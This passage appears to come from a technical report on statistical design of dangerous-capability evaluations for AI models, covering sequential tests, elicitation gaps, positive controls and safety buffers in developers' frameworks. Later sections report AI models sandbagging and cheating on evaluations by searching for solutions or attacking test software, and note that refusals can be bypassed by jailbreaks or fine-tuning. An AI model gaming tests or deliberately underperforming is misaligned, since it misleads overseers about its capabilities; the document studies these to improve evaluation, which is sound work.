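Tests that choose items by difficulty also require knowing how difficult each item is. Balkır and colleagues calculate that calibrating their items saves resources overall only after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset, and Pilditch notes that a calibrated bank may not exist for new or safety-critical tasks. An evaluator with a few dozen newly written biosecurity items lacks such a bank. The plain SPRT needs only the success rates expected at the threshold and at the lower edge, but for a dangerous capability those two numbers come largely from expert judgement.

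## How many items are needed when misses matter most

The length of a sequential test depends on the model's answers, but an evaluator who has chosen the error rates can calculate the average length in advance. A stricter miss rate makes the test longer on average, and nearly all of the extra items are used to clear safe models.

### The average length of a sequential test

In the running example, a success adds 0.511 to the tally and a failure subtracts 0.336. On average, each item therefore lowers the safe model's tally by about 0.082 and raises the tally of the model at the threshold by about 0.087.

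The average number of items is roughly the distance to a boundary divided by this speed. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, derives the formula from Wald's equation, which states that the average final tally equals the average number of items times the average movement per item. Because the test sometimes ends at the wrong boundary, both boundaries appear in each formula:

average items, safe model = [(1 − α) ln(β/(1 − α)) + α ln((1 − β)/α)] / (−0.082)

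average items, model at the threshold = [β ln(β/(1 − α)) + (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α)] / 0.087

With a 5% false alarm rate and a 5% miss rate, the evaluator needs about 32 items on average for the safe model and 30 for the model at the threshold. With a 10% false alarm rate and a 0.1% miss rate, the averages are 72 for the safe model and 26 for the model at the threshold. The table keeps the false alarm rate at 10% and varies the miss rate.

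| Miss rate | Average items, safe model | Average items, model at the threshold | Fixed-length test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29 | 23 | 50 |
| 1% | 46 | 26 | 77 |
| 0.1% | 72 | 26 | 114 |
| 0.01% | 97 | 26 | 150 |

Each tenfold cut in the miss rate adds an average of about 25 items to the test of a safe model and almost none to the test of a dangerous one. The cut moves the lower boundary down by ln(10), or about 2.3, and a safe model's tally takes about 28 items to fall that far. The average increase is slightly smaller because 10% of safe models end at the upper boundary. That boundary depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate, so the number of items needed to flag a model barely changes.

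The number of items needed to clear a safe model therefore grows with ln(1/β), which helps a developer with a large loss ratio. A developer that decides a miss is ten times as bad as it had thought, and cuts the miss rate tenfold in response, needs 25 more items per safe model rather than ten times as many.

These averages are slightly too low because the tally usually overshoots the boundary. In the running example, the overshoot adds roughly three items. An evaluator who needs exact averages for pass/fail items can use the recursive method in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (2021).

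Some published versions of the length formulas contain errors. *AgentAssay* prints one of its formulas with the sign of the denominator reversed, which gives a negative number of items. *Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019) omits the brackets around 1 − β in a formula, and an evaluator who used the formula as printed would expect 11 items instead of 26.

A strict miss rate also reduces the advantage of sequential testing. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, compared the SPRT with fixed-length tests for evidence that arrives continuously, which is a good approximation when each item changes the tally only a little. With equal error rates, the SPRT saves between 36% and 75% of the observations on average, and 51% when both rates are 5%. With unequal rates, the saving can be close to zero in the case that takes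 longer to decide, if both rates are very small. In the running example, the strict test saves 77% of the items for a dangerous model but only 37% for a safe one. If the developer kept false alarms at 10% and went on lowering the miss rate, the saving for a safe model would fall very slowly towards 10%.

Models in the indifference region need the most items, because their tallies hardly drift in either direction. Under the strict targets, a model that solves 37% of the items needs about 100 on average, nearly as many as the fixed-length test, while one that solves 10% needs about 27. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that telling apart models with similar scores may take almost the full benchmark.

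An evaluator should also plan for more items than the average, because under the strict targets roughly one safe model in twenty would still be unclassified after 150 items.

### What a run of failures proves

If a model fails all n independent attempts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on its true success rate, with 95% confidence. A model with success rate q fails n times in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which for small q falls to 5% when n × q is about 3. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 99.9% it becomes 6.9. Kaur calculates that the exact 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57% for a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, and 0.14% for one that gives none to 2,100.

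An evaluator can also start from the success rate to be ruled out and calculate how many straight failures are necessary:

| Success rate to rule out | Failures for a 5% miss rate | For 1% | For 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

A rule that clears a model only if it fails all ten items would flag 97% of safe models, because the safe model solves 30% of the items and fails ten in a row only 2.8% of the time. The ten items in the first row are therefore too few to replace the 114 on the fixed-length test, even though they seem to meet the same strict miss rate.

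Such a test would at least be short, because the evaluator can stop at the first success. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Average sample number* gives the average length as (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)/q. This comes to 3.2 items for the safe model and 2 for the model at the threshold.

The rule works much better if safe models almost never succeed. If the safe model solved only 1% of the items, it would have a 90% chance of failing all ten. An evaluator may therefore gain more from items that sharply separate dangerous models from safe ones than from a larger number of ordinary items.

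Kaur illustrates this with hypothetical attempts by experts to draw harmful output from a model. Suppose an expert's campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then lowers the odds of danger by a factor of nine. If the evaluator instead used a fixed list of prompts, each with a 0.1% chance of success against a dangerous model and 0.05% against an acceptable one, the same effect would take about 4,400 failures. A failed campaign is much weaker evidence if the expert would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models. Five failures would then lower the odds by less than a factor of eight.

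### From a loss ratio to a number of trials

Kaur also works out how many failures a developer needs for a given loss ratio. With L = 100 and even prior odds, a clean result has to lower the odds of danger by a factor of 100. Kaur assumes that a dangerous model produces harm in a share q of trials and that an acceptable model does so half as often. The required number of trials is then

n ≥ ln(L × prior odds) / ln[(1 − q/2)/(1 − q)]

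This gives 915 trials if q is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviews has 2,100 items, so these suites can support this claim for fairly common harms but not for rare ones.

The number of trials needed depends far more on the success rate, q, than on the loss ratio, L. Raising L a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, only doubles the requirement, from 915 trials to 1,829, while lowering q tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, multiplies it by ten.

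Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, and Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary and the harm rates as assumed. The calculation is correct, but the answer depends heavily on its assumptions. For example, Kaur assumes that an acceptable model has half the harm rate of a dangerous one, because that is the improvement most commonly claimed in safety reports. With q at 1%, the developer would need 459 trials if acceptable models never produced harm, and about 4,560 if they produced it 90% as often as dangerous ones.

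A more serious limitation is that 915 trials are enough only if none of them produces a harmful output. An acceptable model with a 0.5% harm rate would produce four or five on average, so a developer that required zero would flag about 99% of such models. To flag only 10% of them and still have a pass lower the odds by a factor of 100, the developer would have to allow some harmful outputs and run about 4,200 trials.

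Kaur's harm rates also describe how often a prompt draws out harmful output, which can be very rare. In a capability test, q is the success rate of a model at the threshold, and the evaluator can choose tasks where that rate is much higher. Gekker and colleagues propose a network attack threshold at which the model succeeds 10% of the time, and for this the same formula gives 86 trials. Evaluators could measure q on a model known to have the ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate.

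### Why repeated runs are not new items

All of these counts assume independent trials. Running ten items ten times each doesn't give 100 independent results, because the model will probably fail an item every time if it lacks a fact the item depends on, and succeed every time if the answer was in its training data.

A standard correction estimates how many independent trials the runs are worth:

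effective trials = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of runs per item, and r is the correlation between runs of the same item. With ten items, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 runs give about as much information as 18 independent trials. More runs of the same items barely help, because the effective number of trials cannot exceed 10/0.5, or 20. Running ten new items once each would add more information than a thousand further runs of the old ones.

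Prompts written from the same template cause a similar problem. Kaur gives the example of families of 25 related prompts with a correlation of 0.1, where the correction divides the effective number of trials by 3.4, so matching 915 independent trials takes about 3,100 prompts. Kaur notes that this correction is only a rough guide when there are no successes, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own success rate. Under that model, the example needs about 1,875 prompts, so the rough correction overestimates the number. Ignoring the dependence would give less than half the number needed.

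Evaluators also have to say what they are counting. In a test for Claude 2's model card, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts had led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. As Kaur points out, a reader can calculate a 95% interval for the share of prompts that lead to such a response, from 0.33% to 3.09%, but cannot calculate the share of responses that are harmful.

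In the UK AI Security Institute's stopping tool, Pilditch estimates the model's success rate on each item separately and treats the items as a sample from a larger population. An evaluator can stop repeating an item once the success rate on it is clear, but keep testing other items while the overall rate is uncertain.

Repeated runs matter when an attacker could also try many times. A model that solves a task on 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. If the attacker could recognise the successful attempt, the evaluator should treat the 20 attempts as one item and score it as a success if any of them succeeds.

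### When items are scarce

Some items are so expensive or slow to produce that an evaluator can get only a few. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It has few very long tasks, and in May 2026 it said its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks.

Suppose an evaluator has five such tasks and a model fails them all. The 95% upper limit on its success rate is then 45%. A model that solves half of all such tasks would fail all five about 3% of the time, so even failing all five can't show that the miss rate is as low as 0.1%.

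The evaluator can get more information from each task by scoring partial progress. In Pilditch's trials, stopping early saved an average of 95% of the planned attempts with continuous scores and 73% with pass/fail scores. But a capability threshold usually concerns finishing the task, so the evaluator also needs to know how well partial progress predicts completion. Steps within one task also depend on each other, so 20 scored steps give far less information than 20 separate tasks.

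Trials with human participants have the same shortage. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person laboratory trial mentioned earlier. The researchers randomly assigned novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks for tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

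In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This result is compatible with the models more than doubling novices' success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

The trial was too small because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If a doubling were the capability threshold, the miss rate would be about 64%.

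A larger trial could fix this, but recruiting enough people would be hard. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with a 10% false alarm rate and a 5% miss rate, the researchers would need about 350 people per group. A 0.1% miss rate would require about 780 per group.

The researchers got a more precise estimate by combining results from all five laboratory tasks. AI raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People in the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 monitored steps at a higher rate than the comparison group. The trial therefore found some signs that AI helped.

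The threshold determines whether this evidence is enough to clear the models. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the models more than doubled success on a typical task and a 0.9% chance that they more than tripled it. With the 1% limit for a loss ratio of 100, the developer would flag the models if the threshold were a doubling and only just clear them if it were a tripling.

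Even that narrow all-clear would apply only to novices using models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools or more skilled users could make a larger difference.

### Deciding whether to keep testing

A developer doesn't have to set the error rates before testing. With a Bayesian stopping rule, the evaluator updates the probability of danger after each item and uses it to decide whether to continue. Pilditch notes that with a fixed prior, this probability remains valid whatever rule ended the test, because it depends only on the prior and the answers. But the miss rate depends on the stopping rule.

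*Personalized Stopping Rules in Bayesian Adaptive Mastery Assessment* (Sapountzi, Bhulai and colleagues, 2021) reports that some tutoring systems consider a skill mastered after three to five correct answers in a row, while Bayesian systems typically require 95% certainty. If a hazard test cleared a model as soon as it failed five items in a row, a model at the threshold would have a 64% chance of being cleared within 63 items. A Bayesian evaluator would also count the successes before that run, which this rule ignores.

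After each answer, Sapountzi and colleagues' own method weighs the length of the test against the certainty of the result. In a hazard test, this means comparing the effort of running more items with the expected loss from deciding now.

For a loss ratio of 100, the 1% limit is the right dividing line once testing has to end. It is a poor place to stop if more items are available, because at that point the developer has the least reason to prefer one decision over the other, and more evidence is especially valuable.

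The table shows when the strict sequential test, which has a 10% false alarm rate and a 0.1% miss rate, is worth running. Losses are in units of one false alarm, and we assume as before that every model is either the safe one or the one at the threshold.

| Probability of danger | Best decision now | Expected cost now | Expected cost after the test | Average items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Clear | 0.10 | 0.10 | 72 |
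| 1% | Flag, just barely | 0.99 | 0.10 | 71 |
| 10% | Flag | 0.90 | 0.10 | 67 |
| 50% | Flag | 0.50 | 0.10 | 49 |
| 90% | Flag | 0.10 | 0.10 | 31 |

The test is worth running only if the probability that the model has the dangerous capability is between 0.1% and 90% before testing. Above 90%, flagging the model without testing is better even if the items are free, because the misses the test would cause outweigh the few false alarms it would prevent. A stricter test could help, but it would need more items.

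At even odds, the test uses an average of 49 items and lowers the expected cost by 40% of the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs a hypothetical $10 million, the developer should be willing to pay up to about $80,000 per item, far more than most written questions cost.

The evaluator has to look more than one item ahead when making this comparison. Starting from even odds of danger, 14 straight failures would bring the odds below 1 in 100, but a single failure lowers them only to 0.71, and the developer would still flag the model. An evaluator who considered only one item at a time would therefore see no value in the next item, flag the model immediately, and never discover that it was safe.

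A full calculation of the best rule works backwards from every possible sequence of answers. With two levels of ability and a fixed price per item, the best rule is an SPRT, which Wald and Wolfowitz proved to be the shortest test on average for its error rates. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) describes a proof that the SPRT minimises a weighted sum of the two error probabilities and the two average test lengths. If the weights come from the prior, the loss ratio and the price of an item, that sum is the developer's total expected cost. The developer can then use those weights to set the test's boundaries instead of choosing error rates directly.

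Delay can matter more than the number of items. Ling and colleagues point out that testing in stages can take longer because later items have to wait for earlier results, while an evaluator can run a fixed-length test all at once. Suppose delay does harm only when the model is safe, because a dangerous one would need safeguards anyway. If the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, the strict test stops being worthwhile if delaying a safe model does more than 80% as much harm as a false alarm. The limit falls to 50% when the probability of danger is 80%.

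An eight-week laboratory trial could easily exceed these limits if the developer held the model back until the trial ended. The developer can instead flag the model now, release it with the stronger safeguards and continue the trial, unless the model is too dangerous to release even with those safeguards. If the trial later clears the model, the false alarm will have lasted only as long as the testing.

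## Allowing for capability the test did not draw out

An evaluator who runs more test items measures a model's score more precisely, but that score will still be too low if the test conditions hold the model back. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model showed in testing and what others could get it to do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim is really a claim about a testing configuration unless it also describes how the testers drew the capability out.

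A model can score below its true capability because the prompts are weak, the tools are poor or broken, the model refuses, or the evaluator cuts it off before it finishes. It could also underperform deliberately. All of these lower the score and make the evaluator more likely to clear the model, so they mostly cause missed hazards. They also reduce false alarms, so a test that greatly understates capability can seem to be working well.

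### Why more items don't help

The 114-item test in the running example has a cut of 41 and misses a model at the threshold 0.1% of the time. If weak prompts let that model solve only 40% of the items instead of 50%, its average score falls from 57 items to about 46. It then solves 40 or fewer about 16% of the time, so the real miss rate is more than 150 times the nominal one.

Adding items makes this worse if the evaluator keeps the nominal miss rate at 0.1%:

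| Items | Flag at | Nominal miss rate | Miss rate if the model is held to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | 41 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 228 | 91 | 0.1% | 46% |
| 456 | 195 | 0.1% | 88% |

Luck affects scores less on a longer test, so the evaluator can move the cut closer to 50% without changing the nominal miss rate. With 456 items, the cut is at 43%, which is above the model's average score when the prompts don't draw out its full capability. A longer test helps only if the evaluator leaves the cut at 36%, lower than random error alone requires. With 228 items, doing so would lower the real miss rate to about 9%.

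The evaluator usually doesn't know whether there is a gap. But even a one-in-ten chance of a gap this size raises the overall miss rate on the 114-item test to about 1.7%. A developer that wants a miss rate of 0.1% therefore needs good evidence that the gap is small.

### METR's 2024 study and the added margin

In 2024, METR measured how much AI agents gain from post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools and take a series of actions. METR tested the agents on 195 tasks from 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, two beginner hacking challenges and questions that required research. The agents ran on versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and could use up to 500,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task.

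In the simplest agent, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. Using unrounded rates, METR calculated a gain of 26 percentage points, about as much as it got by switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. Success rose to 38%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

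A 26-point gap would make the 114-item test miss a model at the threshold almost every time. An 8-point gap would raise the miss rate from 0.1% to about 8%, so even METR's smaller and less certain figure is too large to ignore.

METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. The study may have overstated the gains, because METR chose tasks of a difficulty that suited these agents, or understated them, because METR had no access to the model's weights and few of the tasks were close to a dangerous capability. Two ready-made open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one on the same model, so a careless choice of agent software can also widen the gap between measured and actual capability.

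METR's example evaluation protocol adds a margin based on this finding. The evaluator combines the task results into one score, then adjusts it for further elicitation and other expected improvements before comparing it with the threshold (METR, 2024). METR offered the study as a rough guide to the size of the adjustment. METR's guidelines also ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Another team can later check this declaration by trying to beat the score.

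### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but newer models can use far more. In a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at 71 hacking challenges. All ten were still improving at the limit.

The researchers also ran six models on five other benchmarks. Raising the budget from its typical published level to the largest they tried added about 12 points each on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. It added about 1 point or less on two software benchmarks and a medical one. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Newer models usually got further with large budgets,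 so a gap measured on last year's model may understate the gap for this year's.

McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of the model's submitted answers was right. In half the attempts, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. An evaluator should choose the condition that matches the threat. Someone breaking into a computer can often see at once whether an attack has worked, while someone growing a virus may have to wait much longer to find out.

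The software around the model can matter as much as the budget. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds, the programs that organise an agent's work, on general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate differed by 28 percentage points between the best scaffold and the worst when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points. One scaffold also had different tools, which may explain part of the difference. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this.

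The gap can also grow after release, even if nobody changes the model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, and the best scaffolds fixed about 83% of the weaker models' errors. Next year's models may therefore help people get more out of a model that a developer clears today.

These studies compare set-ups that the researchers chose themselves. None measures the gap a developer most needs to know, between its own score on a dangerous-capability test and what outsiders later got from the same model.

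### When fine-tuning can bound what a model can do

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, works best when a model has a skill but doesn't use it. Refusals are the clearest case, and METR expects a small amount of fine-tuning to remove most of them. If the evaluator can reliably tell good answers from bad ones, and trains the model on tasks similar to those in the test until results on separate test items stop improving, another team using similar methods is unlikely to do much better.

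The bound is less reliable if the evaluator has few training examples or cannot recognise the best answers. Human demonstrations may also teach the model to work as people do when another approach would suit it better. Tasks that take weeks are hard to train on.

Fine-tuning may also fail to match what a good scaffold can do. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained models to do without a scaffold what a model of the same size could do with one. The trained models remained worse, though larger models, longer written reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also proves, under an unproven assumption from complexity theory, that a scaffold that runs a search can solve problems that a model reasoning only briefly cannot. An evaluator should therefore test the fine-tuned model inside a good scaffold.

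The opposite mistake is to teach the model a skill it didn't have. The new skill belongs in the assessment if attackers could do the same training, but counting it may cause a false alarm if they will never be able to fine-tune the model.

Whether a bound holds therefore depends on who else will work on the model. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to match their effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve. One company's framework lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives it only 50% on this point because the framework doesn't show that these methods match what attackers could do. If a developer hosts the model and doesn't let users fine-tune it, a skilled internal team could plausibly get more out of it than a lone attacker. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep improving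 the model for years, and no evaluator can match that effort in advance. The Forum suggests treating a result as valid for a limited time.

### Removing refusals and reading the failures

An evaluator can remove one common source of misses by testing a version of the model with few or no refusals. The Forum considers this good practice because attackers can often get past refusals with jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own agent software (METR, 2026).

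The next step is to read the record of every failed attempt. In its guidelines for elicitation, METR (2024) sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- Spurious failures have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, a crashed tool or a program that cuts off the instructions. The evaluator should fix these even during the final test, or count the attempt as a success.
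- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. The evaluator should try to reduce them on practice tasks, but let them stand in the final test.
- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that never checks may make more mistakes. The evaluator can either fix these during the test or work on them beforehand and accept those that remain.

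Suppose a model solves 38 of the 114 items, three short of the threshold for a flag. The evaluator reads the 76 failures and finds that nine came from refusals or a broken tool. The evaluator fixes these problems and reruns the nine items, and the model solves four of them. This raises its score to 42, so the evaluator flags it.

The evaluator must not rerun every failure, because if the safe model had a second, independent attempt at each item it failed, it would solve 51% of the items and look as dangerous as the model at the threshold. METR describes its categories as informed guesses that it has not tested experimentally, so a second reader should check how the evaluator sorted the failures.

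The pattern of results can also reveal a problem with how the test was run. A model should succeed often on easy items and less often on harder ones. If it fails many easy items, it may have been given poor tools or instructions, especially if earlier models did better on those items.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a model that the evaluator already knows to have the ability. If the test fails to detect the ability in that model, a low score from a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. METR recommends running the whole procedure on a familiar model to see whether the score is about right.

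METR also suggests using a password-locked model, which has been trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret password. One team measures what the model can do with the password, and another team tries to draw out the same ability without it. If the model solves 50% of the items when unlocked and the second team gets it to solve 40%, that team's methods left a gap of 10 percentage points.

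This is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether an evaluator could detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse than it can because it is being tested. Fine-tuning can help if the model also underperforms on the training tasks and the graders can tell that better answers are possible. Other warning signs are a score well below the trend of earlier models and unexpected failures in one sensitive area. None is conclusive, since abilities sometimes develop unevenly for ordinary reasons.

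Controls have limits too. A model deliberately trained to underperform may be easier to restore to full performance than one that came to underperform on its own. A control also shows only whether the evaluator can recover a known ability, so it can't reveal abilities that nobody has yet drawn out.

### Turning the remaining gap into a lower cut score

Suppose the controls suggest a gap of 10 percentage points that the evaluator can't close. A model at the threshold would then average 40%, so the evaluator should use 40% instead of 50% for t in the cut-score formula. On 114 items, keeping the miss rate at 0.1% means flagging a model at 30 correct answers instead of 41.

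The number of false alarms this causes depends on whether the gap also lowers the safe model's score. If the safe model still solves 30% of the items, its false alarm rate rises from 10% to about 83%. If its score also falls by a fifth, to 24%, the rate rises to only about 32%. An evaluator can investigate this by testing a weaker model with the ordinary set-up and then with a better set-up.

The test would need about 440 items to bring false alarms back to 10% if the safe model still solves 30%, or 166 if it solves 24%. If better tools halved the gap, so that the model at the threshold averaged 45% and the safe model still solved 30%, the test would need only about 200 items.

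The estimate of the gap has its own error, which would typically be about 6.6 points if the evaluator measured the gap by running one password-locked model on the 114 items with and without the password. Adding this to the test's random error, as with the expert panel's error earlier, lowers the cut to about 15%, at which the test would flag nearly every safe model.

Running the control on 2,000 harmless items would reduce the typical error to about 1.6 points and allow a cut near 25%. But the evaluator would have to assume that the gap is the same on dangerous tasks. METR's study gives a reason to doubt this, because developers may have done less to improve performance on dangerous tasks, leaving more room for easy gains. This shift also covers only the model as it was during testing, so growth in ability before the next test needs a separate allowance.

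### When the score is too high

Leaked answers cause the opposite error. Suppose the safe model was trained on the answers to 11 of the 114 items and now always gets them right. It still solves 30% of the others, but its chance of reaching the original cut of 41 rises from 10% to about 62%.

METR advises evaluators to look for specific evidence of memorisation before they exclude an item that a model solved. Such evidence might be that the model quoted a published solution word for word, or wrote a complete program at once for a task that normally takes several rounds of debugging. Without this requirement, an evaluator under pressure to release a model could dismiss real successes as memorised and miss a dangerous capability.

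Models can also inflate their scores by breaking the rules of a test. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model the institute checked sometimes tried a forbidden shortcut, such as searching the internet for a solution or attacking the test software. The rate of such attempts was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reviews the records by hand to keep successful attempts out of its published results.

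The verdict can depend on how the evaluator scores shortcuts. Suppose a model takes a shortcut on 16 of the 114 items and honestly solves 36 of the other 98. If the evaluator counts the shortcuts as failures, the score is 36 and the evaluator clears the model. If the evaluator counts them as successes, the score is 52 and the evaluator flags the model. If the evaluator discards those 16 items, the cut for a 98-item test with the same miss rate is 34, so a score of 36 still gets the model flagged. The best solution is to block the shortcut and run the items again, because the model may have been able to solve them honestly.

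Research & Development World reports that METR's estimate of the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time depended on how METR treated the model's cheating attempts. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted them as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours if it discarded them. The 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

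False alarms also become common when the test measures something easier than the harm requires, such as answering written questions about laboratory work. As models improve, safe ones may also score above the threshold on such a test. The test is then saturated, and evaluators can no longer use it to clear new models.

A flag from a saturated test is also weak evidence that the model is dangerous. A flag multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − β)/α, which is about 10 for the original 114-item test. If 95% of safe models score above the cut, the multiplier is only 1.05.

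METR's 2024 protocol set a cautious limit that newer models have exceeded. METR considered a substantial risk of catastrophe unlikely if a model's score corresponded to tasks that take a person less than an hour. Even the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than 11 times that limit, although METR calculated the estimate differently. Exceeding the limit meant that this test could no longer rule out a substantial risk as unlikely, not that the model was dangerous.

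Raising the cutoff on a saturated test would let the evaluator clear models again, but it would also cause more missed hazards unless new evidence showed that a model at the threshold scores higher than the experts had thought. Without that evidence, the evaluator needs new items that are closer to the actual harm and a new estimate of how a model at the threshold would score on them.

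## Setting a safety buffer below the threshold

A safety buffer is the distance between the capability level that triggers an alarm in an evaluation and the capability threshold itself. It allows for growth in the model's capabilities after a test. The developer may train the model further or give it better tools before the next test, and if the model then turns out to be dangerous, the developer may need months to put safeguards in place.

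A model that sets off the alarm is therefore usually still under the threshold, and flagging it counts as a false alarm. The developer accepts this because a model just under the threshold could cross it before the next test.

### The published rules

Anthropic and Google both initially set a numerical buffer and later dropped it. They measured it in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computation. If a new method achieves with one unit of computation what used to take four, effective compute has quadrupled.

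The table compares Anthropic's 2023 policy with the 2025 and 2026 versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and with three versions of Google's framework.

| Policy | When the developer assesses its models | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute and every 3 months | 6x in effective compute |
| Google 1.0, May 2024 | Every 6x in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning | 6x in effective compute or 3 months of fine-tuning |
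| Anthropic 2.0 and 2.2, October 2024 and May 2025 | After 4x in effective compute or 6 months | No number, only informal forecasts |
| Google 2.0, February 2025 | "Regularly" | An alert threshold, with no number |
| Google 3.1, April 2026 | Before a new model's first external release, and after material gains | An alert threshold "marginally earlier" than the critical level |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, plus extra analyses | None stated |

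In 2023 Anthropic made the buffer larger than the test interval so that it could keep training a model while it ran the tests. A model just over 6x below the threshold wouldn't set off the alarm, but at the next test, after another 4x, it would still be 1.5x below. Google's first framework set both the interval and the buffer at 6x, so a model just outside the buffer could reach the critical level by the next test. Google said it was confident that its tests would raise the alarm before a model came within 6x, so the actual buffer may have been somewhat larger.

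Google also counted compute and fine-tuning separately. A model that had gained 5x in effective compute and two months of fine-tuning would not yet be due for a test, although the combined gains might put it past the critical level.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the 6x figure because it judged the science too immature to set a precise buffer, and it doubled the calendar interval from three months to six. Instead, it informally forecasts how much test results will improve before the next round. If a model is only just below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer may limit further training to less than the usual 4x. Anthropic also leaves headroom in case somebody modifies or steals the model in the months after testing, though it calls these effects very difficult to estimate.

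Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and version 3.4 contains neither the 4x trigger nor a buffer. Anthropic kept a calendar interval, but for publishing risk reports. Each report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so just before the next report appears, the latest one may describe models from seven months earlier. To fill this gap, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It promises another within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It does not define "significantly" numerically.

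In 2025, Google introduced the alert threshold, an evaluation result that warns that a model could reach a critical level before the next round of tests. If progress outpaces the buffer, Google can test more often or move the alert threshold. Since April 2026, Google has also been able to base the alert on expert assessments and other information. According to *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, an entry by the tracking site ConductAtlas about the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, that model reached the alert threshold for cyberattack.

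The April 2026 version also added Tracked Capability Levels, which apply to harm that is significant but not severe. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a company announcement that Google later updated, describes them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. Each level is a capability threshold in its own right, unlike an alert threshold, which indicates that a model is getting close to a critical level. A model that reaches a Tracked Capability Level gets safeguards in proportion to the smaller harm.

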